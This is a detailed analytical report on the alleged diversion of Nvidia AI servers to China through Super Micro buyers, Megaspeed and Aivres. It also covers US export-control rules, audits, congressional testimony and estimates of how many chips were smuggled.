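According to the US Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, Liaw and Chang worked with brokers who had customers in China. They got executives of a firm the indictment calls only "Company-1" to order servers as if for the firm's own use. Super Micro assembled many of the servers in the United States, shipped them to its site in Taiwan and delivered them to Company-1 in Southeast Asia. A logistics firm then repacked them in unmarked boxes for shipment to China. Neither the defendants nor Super Micro had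 a licence to send the servers to China.

Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. The most specific figure in the charges is at least $510 million worth of US-assembled servers that allegedly went to China between late April and mid-May 2025, though news reports often treat the full $2.5 billion as diverted. Those were the last weeks before exporters were due to start complying with the AI Diffusion Rule, and the dates fit a rush to beat that deadline.

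Prosecutors have not publicly named Company-1, but Bloomberg identified it as OBON, of Bangkok. Bloomberg Law's *US Said to Suspect Nvidia Chips Smuggled to Alibaba Via Thailand* (2026) describes OBON as a key company behind Thailand's national AI effort and lists the Chinese technology group Alibaba among several final customers. Both claims come from unnamed people familiar with the matter and go further than the March indictment, which charges neither company.

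As Company-1 bought more, Super Micro's compliance staff put shipments on hold and began audits, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), a summary of the indictment. Liaw and Chang allegedly worked to get the holds lifted. Chang also allegedly arranged for a "friendly" auditor and helped produce false leases, so that Company-1 would seem to have enough data-centre space for everything it was buying.

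For a Super Micro audit in August 2025, the group allegedly filled a rented warehouse with "dummy" servers, which looked like the real ones but did not work. Prosecutors say the whole scheme used thousands of dummies. Some were used again in December 2025, when the Commerce Department sent an officer to inspect Company-1's purchases. Before the visit, Sun and another broker allegedly used a hair dryer to loosen labels and serial-number stickers and move them to the dummies, while surveillance cameras filmed them. Prosecutors say the real servers had already left for China. An inspector who only counts servers and reads their labels cannot confirm that the real ones are there.

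### The replies, and the case since March

Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 to four counts. They include conspiracies to violate export controls, to smuggle goods and to obstruct justice, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). The plea is part of a deal with prosecutors, and the court will sentence Sun in September 2027, according to Constantin's *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (2026).

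Liaw pleaded not guilty on 1 April, according to Bloomberg Law's *Super Micro Co-Founder Pleads Not Guilty in China Smuggling Case* (2026). Chang has not appeared in court. Liaw's trial was to start in November 2026, but the trade-blog article *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case* (Patel, 2026) reports that it was moved to March 2027 after Liaw's lawyer disclosed that Super Micro had received a grand jury subpoena that could matter to the defence.

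Sun's guilty plea establishes only Sun's own guilt, and a US jury may not treat it as evidence that Liaw or Chang is guilty. Sun could still testify against them, and a sentencing date some months after Liaw's trial would leave time for that.

Super Micro is not a defendant, as the company noted on the day of the charges in *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office* (2026). It put Liaw and Chang on leave, dismissed Sun and later cut ties with all three. Its chief executive, Charles Liang, wrote that he was "deeply saddened and shocked" and that the men had deceived the company too. The independent directors began an investigation with outside lawyers and consultants. In August the company said that its current senior leaders had not known of the scheme. Nvidia responded to the indictment by saying that "strict compliance is a top priority", according to DIGITIMES.

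In August 2026, prosecutors in Taiwan indicted nine people for allegedly helping to forge documents that covered up illegal server exports to China. The nine include a senior manager at Nvidia and two Super Micro employees, according to Slashdot's *Nvidia Senior Manager Linked To Supermicro Scheme Smuggling AI Servers To China* (2026), which relays an Ars Technica report. If a court accepts the charges, it will be harder to blame the affair on one executive and a few helpers.

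### How chips reach their users

Nvidia rarely hands a chip to the person who will use it. There are four main routes from the designer to the user:

1. The largest cloud companies, such as Microsoft and Google, negotiate with Nvidia directly, and contract manufacturers build servers to their designs.
2. A server maker such as Super Micro, Dell or Lenovo buys chips from Nvidia, builds them into servers and sells those to the company that will run them.
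3. A server maker sells to a distributor or reseller, which sells the servers on, sometimes to another reseller.
4. A cloud company obtains chips in one of these ways and rents out the computing power.

Nvidia knows a lot about a cloud giant that orders from it every quarter and has data centres anyone can visit. It may know almost nothing about a company that buys its chips through two resellers in turn. The documents described Company-1 as a data-centre operator buying from a server maker, which is the second route. If the charges are true, Company-1 was really a reseller with customers in China, and the sale took the third route.

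A sale to Thailand did not normally need a licence at the time because Thailand was outside the country groups that BIS had covered in October 2023. Officials reviewed an order in advance only if the buyer had a Chinese parent company, so Super Micro had to judge the buyer itself.

### What a server maker checks

A careful seller first looks up the buyer's registration, address and owners, including the ultimate parent for the headquarters test. It then uses software to compare those names with the Entity List and other US government lists. The buyer signs an end-user certificate, a statement of who will use the goods, where and for what, usually with a promise not to resell them without permission. Finally, the seller looks for red flags, such as a customer with no website, a delivery address that belongs to a freight company, or an order far too big for the buyer's business.

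Each check is weak against a real company that is willing to lie. A Thai firm with a part in the national AI programme has a genuine registration and a good reason to want chips. Screening software finds only names that are already on a list. The certificate records only what the buyer states, and prosecutors say that Company-1's executives and the defendants prepared false papers to show the firm as the end user. The remaining check was to look for red flags. Super Micro's staff evidently noticed some, since they stopped shipments, but the people who allegedly answered their questions were part of the scheme.

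The checks also tend to stop at the first buyer, partly because the law allows this. Under BIS's "know your customer" guidance, exporters have no duty to verify a customer's certificate or other statements unless they see red flags or a rule expressly requires it.

Resellers also guard their customers' names, because a server maker that knew them could sell to those customers directly. The server maker has a contract with its own buyer but usually none with the next one, so it has no right to enter the next buyer's building or see its books. The employees who know a customer best are generally in sales, and their pay depends on closing the deal.

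### The electricity the servers would have needed

A seller could still have tested Company-1's story, without knowing anything about its customers, by checking whether the servers could run where the buyer said they would. AI servers use so much electricity that running a large number of them requires a purpose-built site with its own grid connection.

The indictment mentions servers with H100, H200 and B200 chips but gives no breakdown, so the table shows the two extremes. Both are based on an assumed eight chips per server and typical prices for the period. The power figures are Nvidia's specified maximums for its own servers of each type. Cooling and other losses add 40%, a reasonable allowance in a hot country.

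| | All H100 or H200 | All B200 |
|---|---|---|
| Price of one server | $300,000 | $500,000 |
| Servers for $2.5 billion | about 8,300 | 5,000 |
| Maximum power of one server | 10.2 kilowatts | 14.3 kilowatts |
| Power for all the servers | 85 megawatts | 72 megawatts |
| With cooling and losses | about 120 megawatts | about 100 megawatts |

Estimates of Thailand's data-centre capacity vary with what they count, but a common figure for 2024 is around 350 megawatts. Company-1 would have needed roughly a third of that. Most of the existing space already had tenants, and older halls often cannot power or cool racks of AI servers. Even if prices were about three times as high as assumed, Company-1 would still have needed about a tenth of national capacity.

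The April and May 2025 shipments look strange by the same test. At these prices, $510 million buys 1,000 to 1,700 servers, which need 20–24 megawatts of power. Few companies could install that much equipment in three weeks.

Storing servers is extremely expensive, so an honest buyer whose new data centre wasn't ready would have ordered them later. An H100 rented for roughly $2 an hour in 2025, so a server with eight of them could earn about $140,000 a year. A company that left 5,000 such servers in their boxes would give up about $700 million a year, while the chips lost value as newer models came out. Delays do happen, though, and a buyer could say it was storing the servers until its data centre opened, so a seller should not treat every full warehouse as proof of smuggling.

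The false leases suggest that somebody at Super Micro asked where the servers would go. A lease is weak evidence, because the buyer supplies it. A connection agreement with the electricity company is better evidence, particularly if the seller gets it directly from that company, and so is a visit to the building where the servers are running. BIS took a similar approach in May 2025, when it published new warning signs for AI chip sales, including a data centre that cannot show it has the power and cooling for the chips it has ordered.

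The test depends on a buyer's total purchases, so a buyer can evade it by splitting its orders among several server makers, each of which sees a plausible amount. Nvidia supplies all of the server makers and can more easily add up the orders, but only if they tell it who their customers are.

### Other prosecutions and how they came to light

Super Micro's staff at least knew the servers were leaving the United States. In several other cases, the smugglers bought through American companies. A sale from one US company to another needs no export licence, so the seller may never ask the questions that a foreign order would prompt. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) finds the same features across five prosecutions, including buyers that appeared legitimate, relabelled goods and transit through Southeast Asia.

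In the best documented of these cases, Hao Global, a small company in the Houston area, and its owner, Alan Hao Hsu, pleaded guilty in October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful exports. Between October 2024 and May 2025, they and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s, according to the US Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*. FOX 26 Houston's *Feds say Houston-linked ‘Operation Gatekeeper’ broke $160M A.I. chip smuggling pipeline* reports that the money came largely from China, with prosecutors tracing more than $50 million in wire transfers.

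Court documents quoted by The Wire China show how a seller could miss the source of a buyer's money. On 15 January 2025 a company called Fortune Global wired Hao Global $1.5 million. Two days later Hsu paid Lenovo the same amount as a deposit on a $55.6 million order for 300 boards carrying 2,400 chips. Lenovo received the deposit from a Texas company that was buying goods in the United States. It could have asked why a small Texas firm wanted 2,400 highly sought-after chips, but it would have needed Hsu's bank records to find the payment from Fortune Global.

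A tip seems to have exposed the network. In *Criminal Complaint*, a BIS agent's sworn statement against another alleged member, Fox (2025) recounts that agents were told on 10 May 2025 about pallets of Nvidia chips in a New Jersey warehouse. Two days later they went there, one of them undercover, and watched people replace Nvidia's labels with those of "Sandkyan", apparently a made-up company. The export paperwork described such goods as "adapters" or "contactor controllers". BIS detained the chips. The intended recipient thought the undercover agent had stolen them, and one of the alleged conspirators offered $1 million to get them back. Shipping records then helped agents connect Hao Global's purchases to the same logistics company.

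In the Florida case, which prosecutors brought in November 2025, the alleged front company, Janford Realtor, had no property business. Two shipments containing 400 A100s, the generation before the H100, allegedly reached China. Agents stopped two more, of H100s and H200s. An estate agent ordering data-centre chips is an obvious warning sign, which suggests that the supplier either did not look or, as prosecutors allege of one Alabama dealer, was part of the plan.

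A California company, ALX Solutions, allegedly bought 205 H100s and named customers in other Asian countries. Prosecutors charged two people over its exports in August 2025. A US export control officer in Singapore had visited the address given for one large delivery and found no such customer there. But the Commerce Department has very few such officers abroad, and the dummy servers in Southeast Asia suggest that a visit can fail if the buyer has time to prepare.

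Prosecutors have also brought charges over a $170 million order for servers that was blocked before delivery. It is the only one of these cases in which no chips reached the buyers, but prosecutors could still prosecute the attempt because conspiring to break the export rules is itself a crime.

In another case, agents arrested Greg Lui on 1 October 2026. Prosecutors accuse him of using false paperwork and shipments through third countries to smuggle more than $300 million worth of servers to China, according to the US Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026). CNA's *US arrests man over alleged smuggling of US$300 million* (2026) reports that Lui allegedly sent the goods in 2023 and 2024 through a company called Earthmade Computer. If so, the newest servers had been in China for almost two years before the arrest. AI chips stay useful for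 perhaps five or six years, so even a successful prosecution may come after much of that time has passed, and its value lies mostly in deterring other smugglers.

### Who is liable and who profits

The export charge in the Super Micro case carries up to 20 years in prison, and the smuggling and fraud conspiracy charges carry up to five years each. But some of those involved are hard for US prosecutors to reach. Chang is a citizen of Taiwan, which has no extradition treaty with the United States, and the customers are in China. Taiwan's own prosecutions help make up for the lack of a treaty, but they don't reach the customers.

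The companies' position is less clear. A server maker that did not know its Thai buyer would send the servers on has probably broken no rule, but it may be liable if its own executives arranged the onward shipment. Under US law, a company can be guilty of a crime that employees commit in the course of their work and partly for its benefit, even when they break company policy. Super Micro says the men deceived it, but that would not by itself rule out charges. Prosecutors do consider how seriously a company took compliance and whether it cooperates, and the holds and audits count in Super Micro's favour.

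Super Micro kept a little over a tenth of its revenue as gross profit in those years, so sales of $2.5 billion would have earned it about $300 million. Nvidia keeps more than 70%. If its chips made up 70% of the price of the servers, its gross profit on them was over $1.2 billion, about four times as much, although it was a step further from the buyer and from any liability. Nvidia may not have gained from the diversion, because its chips were scarce and it could probably have sold them to someone else. Super Micro competes with Dell and others for every order, so an extra customer of this size was worth far more to it than to Nvidia.

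The maximum civil fine is twice the transaction's value, so a seller that earns 12% on a sale loses money on average if its chance of paying that fine is above 6%. But the fine applies only to violations, and a seller commits none if it sells lawfully to the first buyer and notices nothing wrong. Its chance of being fined is then close to zero, however many of its servers end up in China. Sellers can't safely ignore warnings, but they have little reason to pay for an investigation that might uncover one and lose them the sale.

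Congress or BIS could change that by making sellers liable for where their chips end up, even if they didn't know about the diversion. Sellers would then investigate their customers much more thoroughly. But they would also be penalized for lies that no reasonable check could have caught, and many would protect themselves by refusing small or unfamiliar customers, or whole countries, so a university in Bangkok would lose its supply because of what Company-1 allegedly did.

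A duty to verify the site of every large order would be cheaper for honest companies. Suppose an independent engineer charges $50,000 to visit a data centre and confirm its power supply. On a $10 million order, that is 0.5% of the price, or about 4% of the server maker's gross profit on the order. On a single $300,000 server, the visit would cost more than the seller's gross profit. The duty would need a threshold, and BIS would have to add up each buyer's orders across sellers to stop buyers from splitting orders to stay below it. US rules cover Nvidia's advanced chips wherever a company builds them into servers, so a Taiwanese or Chinese server maker could not lawfully win the business by skipping the visit.

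If the allegations are true, site visits were not enough at Super Micro, because people inside the company helped to fool its auditors when they visited. Someone whom the sales department can't choose or overrule would have to do the verification. Rewards for informers might also help, since a scheme with thousands of dummy servers needs many people to keep quiet. In 2025, two senators introduced the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which would give whistleblowers a share of the resulting fines.

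In November 2026, BIS announced licence requirements for advanced chips going to five countries, with an exception for buyers headquartered in the United States, EconoTimes reports. An official who earns no commission on the sale will now review the buyer's account of it. But the requirements also delay honest buyers, and officials will still depend largely on documents that the buyer and seller provide.

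## Megaspeed and Aivres: Chinese-linked buyers outside China

Company-1 allegedly hid where its servers were going, whereas the concern with Megaspeed of Singapore and Aivres of California is who is behind the buyer. Both have close ties to China, and each handled several billion dollars of Nvidia hardware, apparently without needing a licence for most of it. US authorities have been investigating Megaspeed since 2024 but have not announced charges against it.

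### The headquarters test

Before November 2023, US chip controls depended mainly on where the chips went. A company in Beijing could not import Nvidia's best chips, but its subsidiary in Singapore could buy and run them there. BIS closed that route with the headquarters test, which it announced on 17 October 2023 and applied from 17 November.

To apply the test, a seller traces the buyer's ownership up to its ultimate parent and checks where that parent is headquartered. A Malaysian company counts as Chinese if its Singaporean parent belongs to a Chinese company. The wording refers to companies, so if the chain ends with a Singaporean company owned by a Chinese citizen, the owner's nationality does not by itself make the buyer Chinese. It also makes no difference if a Chinese company lends the buyer money or rents all the buyer's chips.

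A lot therefore depends on what counts as a headquarters. The place where managers run the business is closer to what most people mean by the word, but it is harder to identify than a registered office, which is easy to look up and cheap to rent.

### Megaspeed's change of owner

Megaspeed began in 2015 as 7Road International, the Singapore arm of 7Road, a Chinese online game company. It split from 7Road in 2023 and took its present name that March, according to business filings described in AsiaOne's *What we know about Megaspeed, Singapore-based customer of Nvidia* (2026). Huang Le, a Chinese businesswoman better known as Alice Huang, was its managing director for the next eight months, and her holding company owned Megaspeed.

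Megaspeed's ownership changed in November 2023, three weeks after BIS announced the headquarters test, according to McGuire, who cites the New York Times. The new owner was Swiftdata, a Singapore company formed that October. Four days after the transfer, Megaspeed became a certified Nvidia cloud partner, a status that *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) describes as a public stamp of approval.

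The timing suggests, but does not prove, that somebody arranged the transfer with the new test in mind. Whether Megaspeed needed a new owner depends on where Alice Huang's holding company had its headquarters. Four days is also very little time to vet a new owner, so Nvidia probably began its review earlier. If so, its staff were already dealing with Megaspeed when the owner changed and had good reason to ask why.

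On paper, Swiftdata is Singaporean. Its only listed officers are two Singapore citizens, who are also Megaspeed's only listed officers. But when New York Times reporters visited Megaspeed's Singapore office in 2025, they found two employees and heard that most of the directors were in China, Grunewald writes. In November 2026, Liang (2026) reported that an interior design firm occupied Swiftdata's registered address. Small holding companies often have odd addresses, so this is weak evidence on its own. After a long search through company records, C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit networks, found a web of ultimate owners who "may have ties" to China.

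### Where Megaspeed's money came from

At the end of 2023, Megaspeed had $5.7 million in cash and $33 million in assets, with no revenue and no experience of running data centres. Its cash was enough to buy 19 servers with eight H100s each, at $300,000 per server. A year later, it reported $3 billion in assets and $294 million in revenue. By November 2025, it had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips worth at least $4.6 billion, making it the largest importer of Nvidia hardware in Southeast Asia.

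Most of the money seems to have come from lenders. McGuire writes that Megaspeed secured a commitment from Alibaba to be its anchor customer and received billions of dollars in financing. Megaspeed's 2024 accounts show less than $1 million in cash going into investments, AsiaOne reports. If that figure is right, lenders or suppliers must have paid for nearly all the servers without the money passing through Megaspeed's accounts. Alibaba also lent Megaspeed money and took its Malaysian business as collateral, according to a Financial Times report that Grunewald cites.

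Alibaba's involvement did not make the purchases unlawful, because a company that passed the headquarters test could generally rent chips to Chinese customers until the rules changed in November 2026. BIS would very probably have refused Alibaba a licence to buy the same chips for its own data centre in Malaysia. But as Megaspeed's customer and lender, Alibaba could get much of what an owner gets, including use of the chips and a claim on the business if Megaspeed failed to repay.

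Deals like this are common, though. American cloud companies also borrow billions of dollars against their chips on the strength of a contract with one big customer. Megaspeed was unusual in how little it had before the deal.

### The search for 50,000 chips

Nvidia says it banned all sales and shipments to Megaspeed in June 2025. Later that year, at the US government's request, it audited the chips Megaspeed already had. Grunewald reports that Nvidia could not find about 50,000 of the 136,000 imported chips. At the average import price, the missing chips were worth about $1.7 billion.

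Stanciuc (2026), in *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban*, explains the gap differently, based on the same Bloomberg reporting. According to this account, Nvidia told US officials that its hardware partners had sold Megaspeed 50,000 fewer chips than they actually had. If so, record-keeping failed before inspection did, since an auditor who starts with the wrong total does not know how many chips to look for.

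In mid-November 2025 Nvidia told Bloomberg that its checks had found everything where it should be. In December it said it had visited more warehouses that held the missing hardware, but it has not said how many chips it found there. It has since said that it identified "substantially" all of the chips, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said the company "counted every one". Nvidia told US officials that it had visited eight data-centre operators, but two of them said they had no Megaspeed equipment. Nvidia declined to comment on that.

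Nvidia's later count may be right, though a cloud company with large debts would have little reason to keep tens of thousands of chips in storage. The dummy servers in the Super Micro case also show why counting boxes is poor evidence. Nvidia could resolve much of the doubt by publishing the serial numbers it checked and where it found them.

The evidence that Megaspeed smuggled chips is weaker than the evidence that it rented them to Chinese companies. US officials suspect that some of the chips went to China, which Megaspeed categorically denies. In a December 2025 statement quoted by China Money Network, the company said that BIS, Malaysia's trade ministry and Nvidia had inspected its sites over six months and found "no evidence of any violations". It has since hired an American law firm to carry out a "comprehensive census" of its chips, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says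 it cooperated with US inspections* (2026). The firm's findings will be more credible if investigators can repeat the count.

Megaspeed kept receiving chips after Nvidia's ban. Stanciuc reports that Malaysian trade records show it imported at least 17,544 GB300s, among Nvidia's newest chips, in November 2025, worth about $787 million. If each is equal to a B300, they add up to about 60,000 H100-equivalents. Nvidia says that the Commerce Department has allowed it to send Megaspeed parts and replacements since the ban, but those can hardly explain a delivery this large. More likely, server makers bought the chips from Nvidia and resold them to Megaspeed. McGuire suggests that one of them may have been Aivres, which had been a main supplier to Megaspeed.

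### How Aivres could buy and export Nvidia servers

Aivres is the American arm of Inspur, one of China's largest server makers. BIS put Inspur on the Entity List in March 2023. According to the Indian newspaper Eastern Mirror's summary of a New York Times investigation, Inspur then renamed its California business Aivres and kept the same offices and staff. From April 2024 to February 2026, Aivres exported at least $5.6 billion of AI technology, including more than $3 billion of servers with Nvidia's Blackwell chips. The $5.6 billion total is more than twice what Company-1 spent at Super Micro. Megaspeed's $4.6 billion probably includes some of these servers, so adding the two sums could count them twice.

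Aivres could do this because of the way three rules fit together:

1. **Buying the chips.** A sale from one Californian company to another is not an export, so Nvidia or a distributor could supply Aivres without a licence, whoever owned it.
2. **Inspur's listing.** The listing did not automatically cover Inspur's subsidiaries. BIS added six more Inspur companies in March 2025, all in China or Taiwan.
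3. **Exporting the servers.** The headquarters test looks at the company receiving the chips. When Aivres sent servers to a buyer with a Singaporean parent, its own Chinese parent did not create a licence requirement.

BIS could not easily have solved the problem by listing Aivres. The statute provides for a list of "foreign persons", as the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026) notes, and Aivres was formed in California, so it would not normally count as a foreign person.

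Aivres could still have broken the law. Nobody may buy controlled goods on behalf of a listed company, so it would matter whether Aivres was trading for itself or acting for Inspur. Their shared offices and staff suggest a close connection, but investigators would need contracts or messages to show who was giving the orders. According to Eastern Mirror, the servers went to Southeast Asia and then to China. Trade records can show the first journey, but a server that arrives in Malaysia may stay there and serve a Chinese customer remotely. Federal officials have begun to look into Aivres's business, but it is unclear how far they have got.

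### The Affiliates Rule and its suspension

BIS had already tried to deal with unlisted subsidiaries through its 50% rule of 30 September 2025, known as the Affiliates Rule. The rule counts both direct and indirect ownership and adds together the stakes of all listed owners.

Suppose a listed company, L, owns 30% of a Malaysian server company. A holding company, H, owns another 25%, and L owns 60% of H. Because L owns more than half of H, the rule also covers H, and H's whole 25% counts. The total is 55%, rather than the 45% that would result from counting only 60% of H's stake, so nobody may send the Malaysian company controlled goods without a licence. If H then sells 6 percentage points of its stake to an unlisted investor, the total falls to 49% and the restriction no longer applies automatically, although the remaining stake is still a red flag for sellers.

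BIS suspended the Affiliates Rule for a year as part of a trade truce with China. The suspension was due to end on 9 November 2026, but BIS extended it to 10 January 2027, so the rule is not in force as of 6 December 2026. It will take effect again in January unless BIS extends the suspension again or changes the rule. DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) links the extension to the truce as well, so the January decision may depend more on trade talks than on how well the rule would work.

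The rule on affiliates of listed companies would probably not have stopped either company. Nvidia's sales to Aivres took place inside the United States. Megaspeed had no known owner on the Entity List, and Alibaba, its customer and reported lender, is not on the list either. The rule also depends on BIS listing companies, and BIS added none between October 2025 and November 2026. AsiaOne's *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026) cites a Reuters report that officials had held off listing more than 100 companies flagged as security risks, including DeepSeek, to avoid raising tensions with Beijing.

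BIS listed Megaspeed on 23 November 2026, along with six linked companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand, including Swiftdata. The listing cites a "significant risk" of diversion but does not state that any diversion took place, according to Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026). Sellers now need a licence to send the seven companies anything subject to US export rules, and applications face a presumption of denial. With the Affiliates Rule suspended, BIS had to name each company separately, and the listing does not cover any subsidiary that BIS missed or that Megaspeed sets up later.

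The listing came about two years after the investigation began, by which time Megaspeed already had its chips. The listing can still make those chips harder to use. DayOne, a large data-centre company, dropped Megaspeed's Malaysian unit after the listing, according to Malaysiakini's *Data centre giant cuts ties with Megaspeed's M'sian unit amid Nvidia controversy* (2026). But servers removed from a data centre have to go somewhere, and investigators who do not know exactly how many there are will struggle to track them.

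### What Jensen Huang told Congress

Jensen Huang faced nearly 12 hours of questions in a closed House interview on 1 December 2026 and testified publicly before the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December. He had acknowledged an affair with Alice Huang, who is not related to him and whom US officials suspect of working for Chinese intelligence. China's embassy calls the allegations groundless smears. Jensen Huang says he never gave her confidential information and did not believe she was a spy.

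The affair matters for export controls because the government relies on Nvidia to judge its own customers, and Nvidia's chief executive had an undisclosed tie to an executive at one of its biggest customers in the region. Stanciuc reports that in late summer 2025 Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, called Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of chip controls, to ask whether BIS had a role in Singapore's detention of Alice Huang. Democrats in Congress are looking into whether Nvidia influenced the Commerce Department's inquiry.

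In the House interview, Huang insisted that Nvidia had complied with all export control laws, according to the Associated Press' *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang wraps marathon 12-hour interview, but leaves lawmakers frustrated* (2026). *Top Five Takeaways From Jensen Huang's Transcribed Interview* (2026), a summary by the House Foreign Affairs Committee's Republican majority, reports that he did not know or could not recall, among other things, how many chips Nvidia had sold to Megaspeed, what checks it had made or why it had stopped selling. He repeatedly named Teter as the person responsible for compliance. A chief executive could be expected to know more about Megaspeed than about most customers, because it bought billions of dollars' worth of hardware and then became the subject of a federal investigation.

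Huang said in 2025 that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". He later told senators that he believed "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it", according to Mollman's *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (2026). He also said he first became aware in 2025 that Megaspeed might be diverting chips, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling* (2026).

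He also explained the June 2025 ban. He said that during a site visit, Megaspeed's people gave the impression that "they did not want us to look at some of the boxes", and Teter put the company on a no-ship list. A few months earlier, Teter had reportedly told a White House official that the reason was bad publicity around Alice Huang. But the New York Times report that made Megaspeed widely known appeared in October 2025, four months after the ban, so the site visit is the more plausible reason. It is also more awkward for Nvidia, because it means the company apparently had grounds for suspicion in June. Yet in November Nvidia assured the press that everything was in place, and it has said that claims of diversion were "thoroughly investigated and debunked" that year.

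Huang did not concede that Megaspeed had diverted any chips. In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he says he believes that Nvidia never sold restricted chips to a customer it thought was diverting them to China. This claim covers only what Nvidia actually believed, and BIS's definition of knowledge is broader than that. It also covers only Nvidia's own sales. McGuire reports that Huang said he could not be held accountable for where Nvidia's customers sold its chips.

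The biggest question is still how many chips Megaspeed received and where they are. McGuire thinks the main purpose of the hearings was to find this out, and that Huang "could not, or would not" answer. It is also unclear what Nvidia knew about Swiftdata in November 2023, or what it told the government after the visit with the unopened boxes. Mollman and Feldman (2026) report in *Jensen Huang hearing* that senators have raised the possibility of subpoenaing Nvidia's board, and that the committee has authorised a subpoena for Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, if he does not appear voluntarily on 17 December.

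### Headquarters, ownership or control

After the affair became public, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Nvidia had been selling to "what were obviously pass-through shell companies". Even if this was obvious, it did not matter under the headquarters test. BIS could interpret that test more strictly, add an ownership test, or add a test of who actually controls the buyer. The table compares these three options, assuming for the control test that the reports about Alibaba's loan are correct.

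| Buyer | Headquarters test | Affiliates Rule, if in force | Control test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba's own subsidiary in Singapore | Needs a licence | No effect, as Alibaba is not listed | Needs a licence |
| Megaspeed under Swiftdata, before its listing | Passes on paper | No effect | Probably needs a licence |
| Foreign company 55% owned by listed companies | Depends on the ultimate parent | Needs a licence | Needs a licence |
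| Aivres, buying in California | Does not apply | Does not apply | Does not apply |
| Singapore start-up with a loan from a Chinese bank | Passes | No effect | May have to prove its independence |

The headquarters test is the easiest to apply. It works well against companies that do not hide their parent companies, including most of China's big technology firms. But registering a company in Singapore to get round the test costs only a few hundred dollars, and Megaspeed's purchases after its change of owner ran to billions. BIS could make this harder by treating the place where managers run the business as the headquarters. Megaspeed might then have failed the test if most of its directors really worked in China. But sellers would have to find out where a buyer's managers work, and many genuine Singapore companies have founders who spend much of the year in China.

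A broader ownership test would count Chinese shareholders whether or not they are on a list. It would give sellers a clear number to check, but a buyer could keep Chinese ownership at 49% or name a friend as the owner on paper, and no ownership test counts loans. A lower threshold would catch more shell companies, but also more ordinary ones. DayOne, for example, began as the international arm of GDS, a Chinese data-centre company, which kept roughly a third of the shares when DayOne became independent. A 25% threshold would have treated DayOne as Chinese, although it is based in Singapore and has now dropped Megaspeed's unit.

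Control comes closest to what worries US officials. A control test would consider who appoints the directors, who can seize the business if it defaults, and whether it could survive without one customer. On the reported facts, Alibaba's position at Megaspeed would at least have required an explanation. But control has no natural limit. British sanctions law has a control test, and in 2023 the Court of Appeal suggested that Vladimir Putin might be said to control every company in Russia. The government had to issue guidance saying it did not read the law so broadly. China's government also has great power over Chinese companies and citizens, so a careless definition could cover nearly any business with a Chinese founder.

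It would be sensible to keep the headquarters test for every sale and investigate who controls the buyer only for large orders. A law firm might charge $500,000 to trace a buyer's owners, lenders and main customers. That is 0.06% of the $787 million delivery of November 2025, but more than the price of a typical H100 server. For Singapore and Malaysia, BIS can now ask for this information itself when it reviews applications under the new licence requirement. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Nvidia-Megaspeed saga could squeeze Singapore's room in chips space* (2026) expect the affair to cause delays for Singapore's companies.

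None of these tests would have applied to Nvidia's sales to Aivres, because the chips had not left the United States. The new licence requirement covers servers that Aivres sends to Malaysia or Singapore, but Aivres could still buy chips freely in California and look for customers in countries the requirement does not cover. To stop Nvidia from selling to Aivres, Congress would probably have to give BIS power over domestic sales to companies with Chinese parents. Such a law would also affect Chinese-owned companies that use their chips in American data centres, where US authorities can inspect the chips far more easily than in Johor.

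## How many chips have been smuggled into China

Nobody has counted the AI chips smuggled into China, so researchers estimate the number from court papers, press reports and trade data. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (April 2026), the most detailed attempt, gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with a 90% chance that the true figure lies between 290,000 and 1.6 million.

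The median estimate would be about a third of all the AI computing power in China. Legal imports and Chinese production together total roughly 1.2 million H100-equivalents, so smuggled chips would make up about 20% of China's computing power at the low end of the range and 57% at the high end. Even the high end would be only about 7% of the world's AI computing power, so smuggling may matter a great deal to Chinese labs without coming close to erasing the American lead. These figures cover only chips that physically entered China, not those that Chinese companies rent abroad.

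### The alleged cases

Epoch AI estimates the total in two ways. The diversion estimate covers chips that left legitimate supply chains for China, and the resale estimate covers chips that passed through the Chinese black market. A smuggled chip normally does both, so the two estimates should roughly agree.

The diversion estimate starts from 12 alleged cases in 2024 and 2025, which total about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. The second number is larger because many of the chips are B200s, each of which counts as about 2.5 H100s.

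| Case | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Super Micro | 80,000 | 141,000 |
| Megaspeed | 50,000 | 111,000 |
| Aperia | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Nine smaller cases | about 18,000 | about 18,000 |

Aperia was one of Nvidia's first official cloud partners in Southeast Asia. Grunewald reports that its chief executive is charged in Singapore with running a smuggling operation and has pleaded not guilty.

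The list leaves out shipments known to have failed. For Hao Global, the Houston company, it includes only the 1,776 H100s that, according to the plea deal, apparently reached China.

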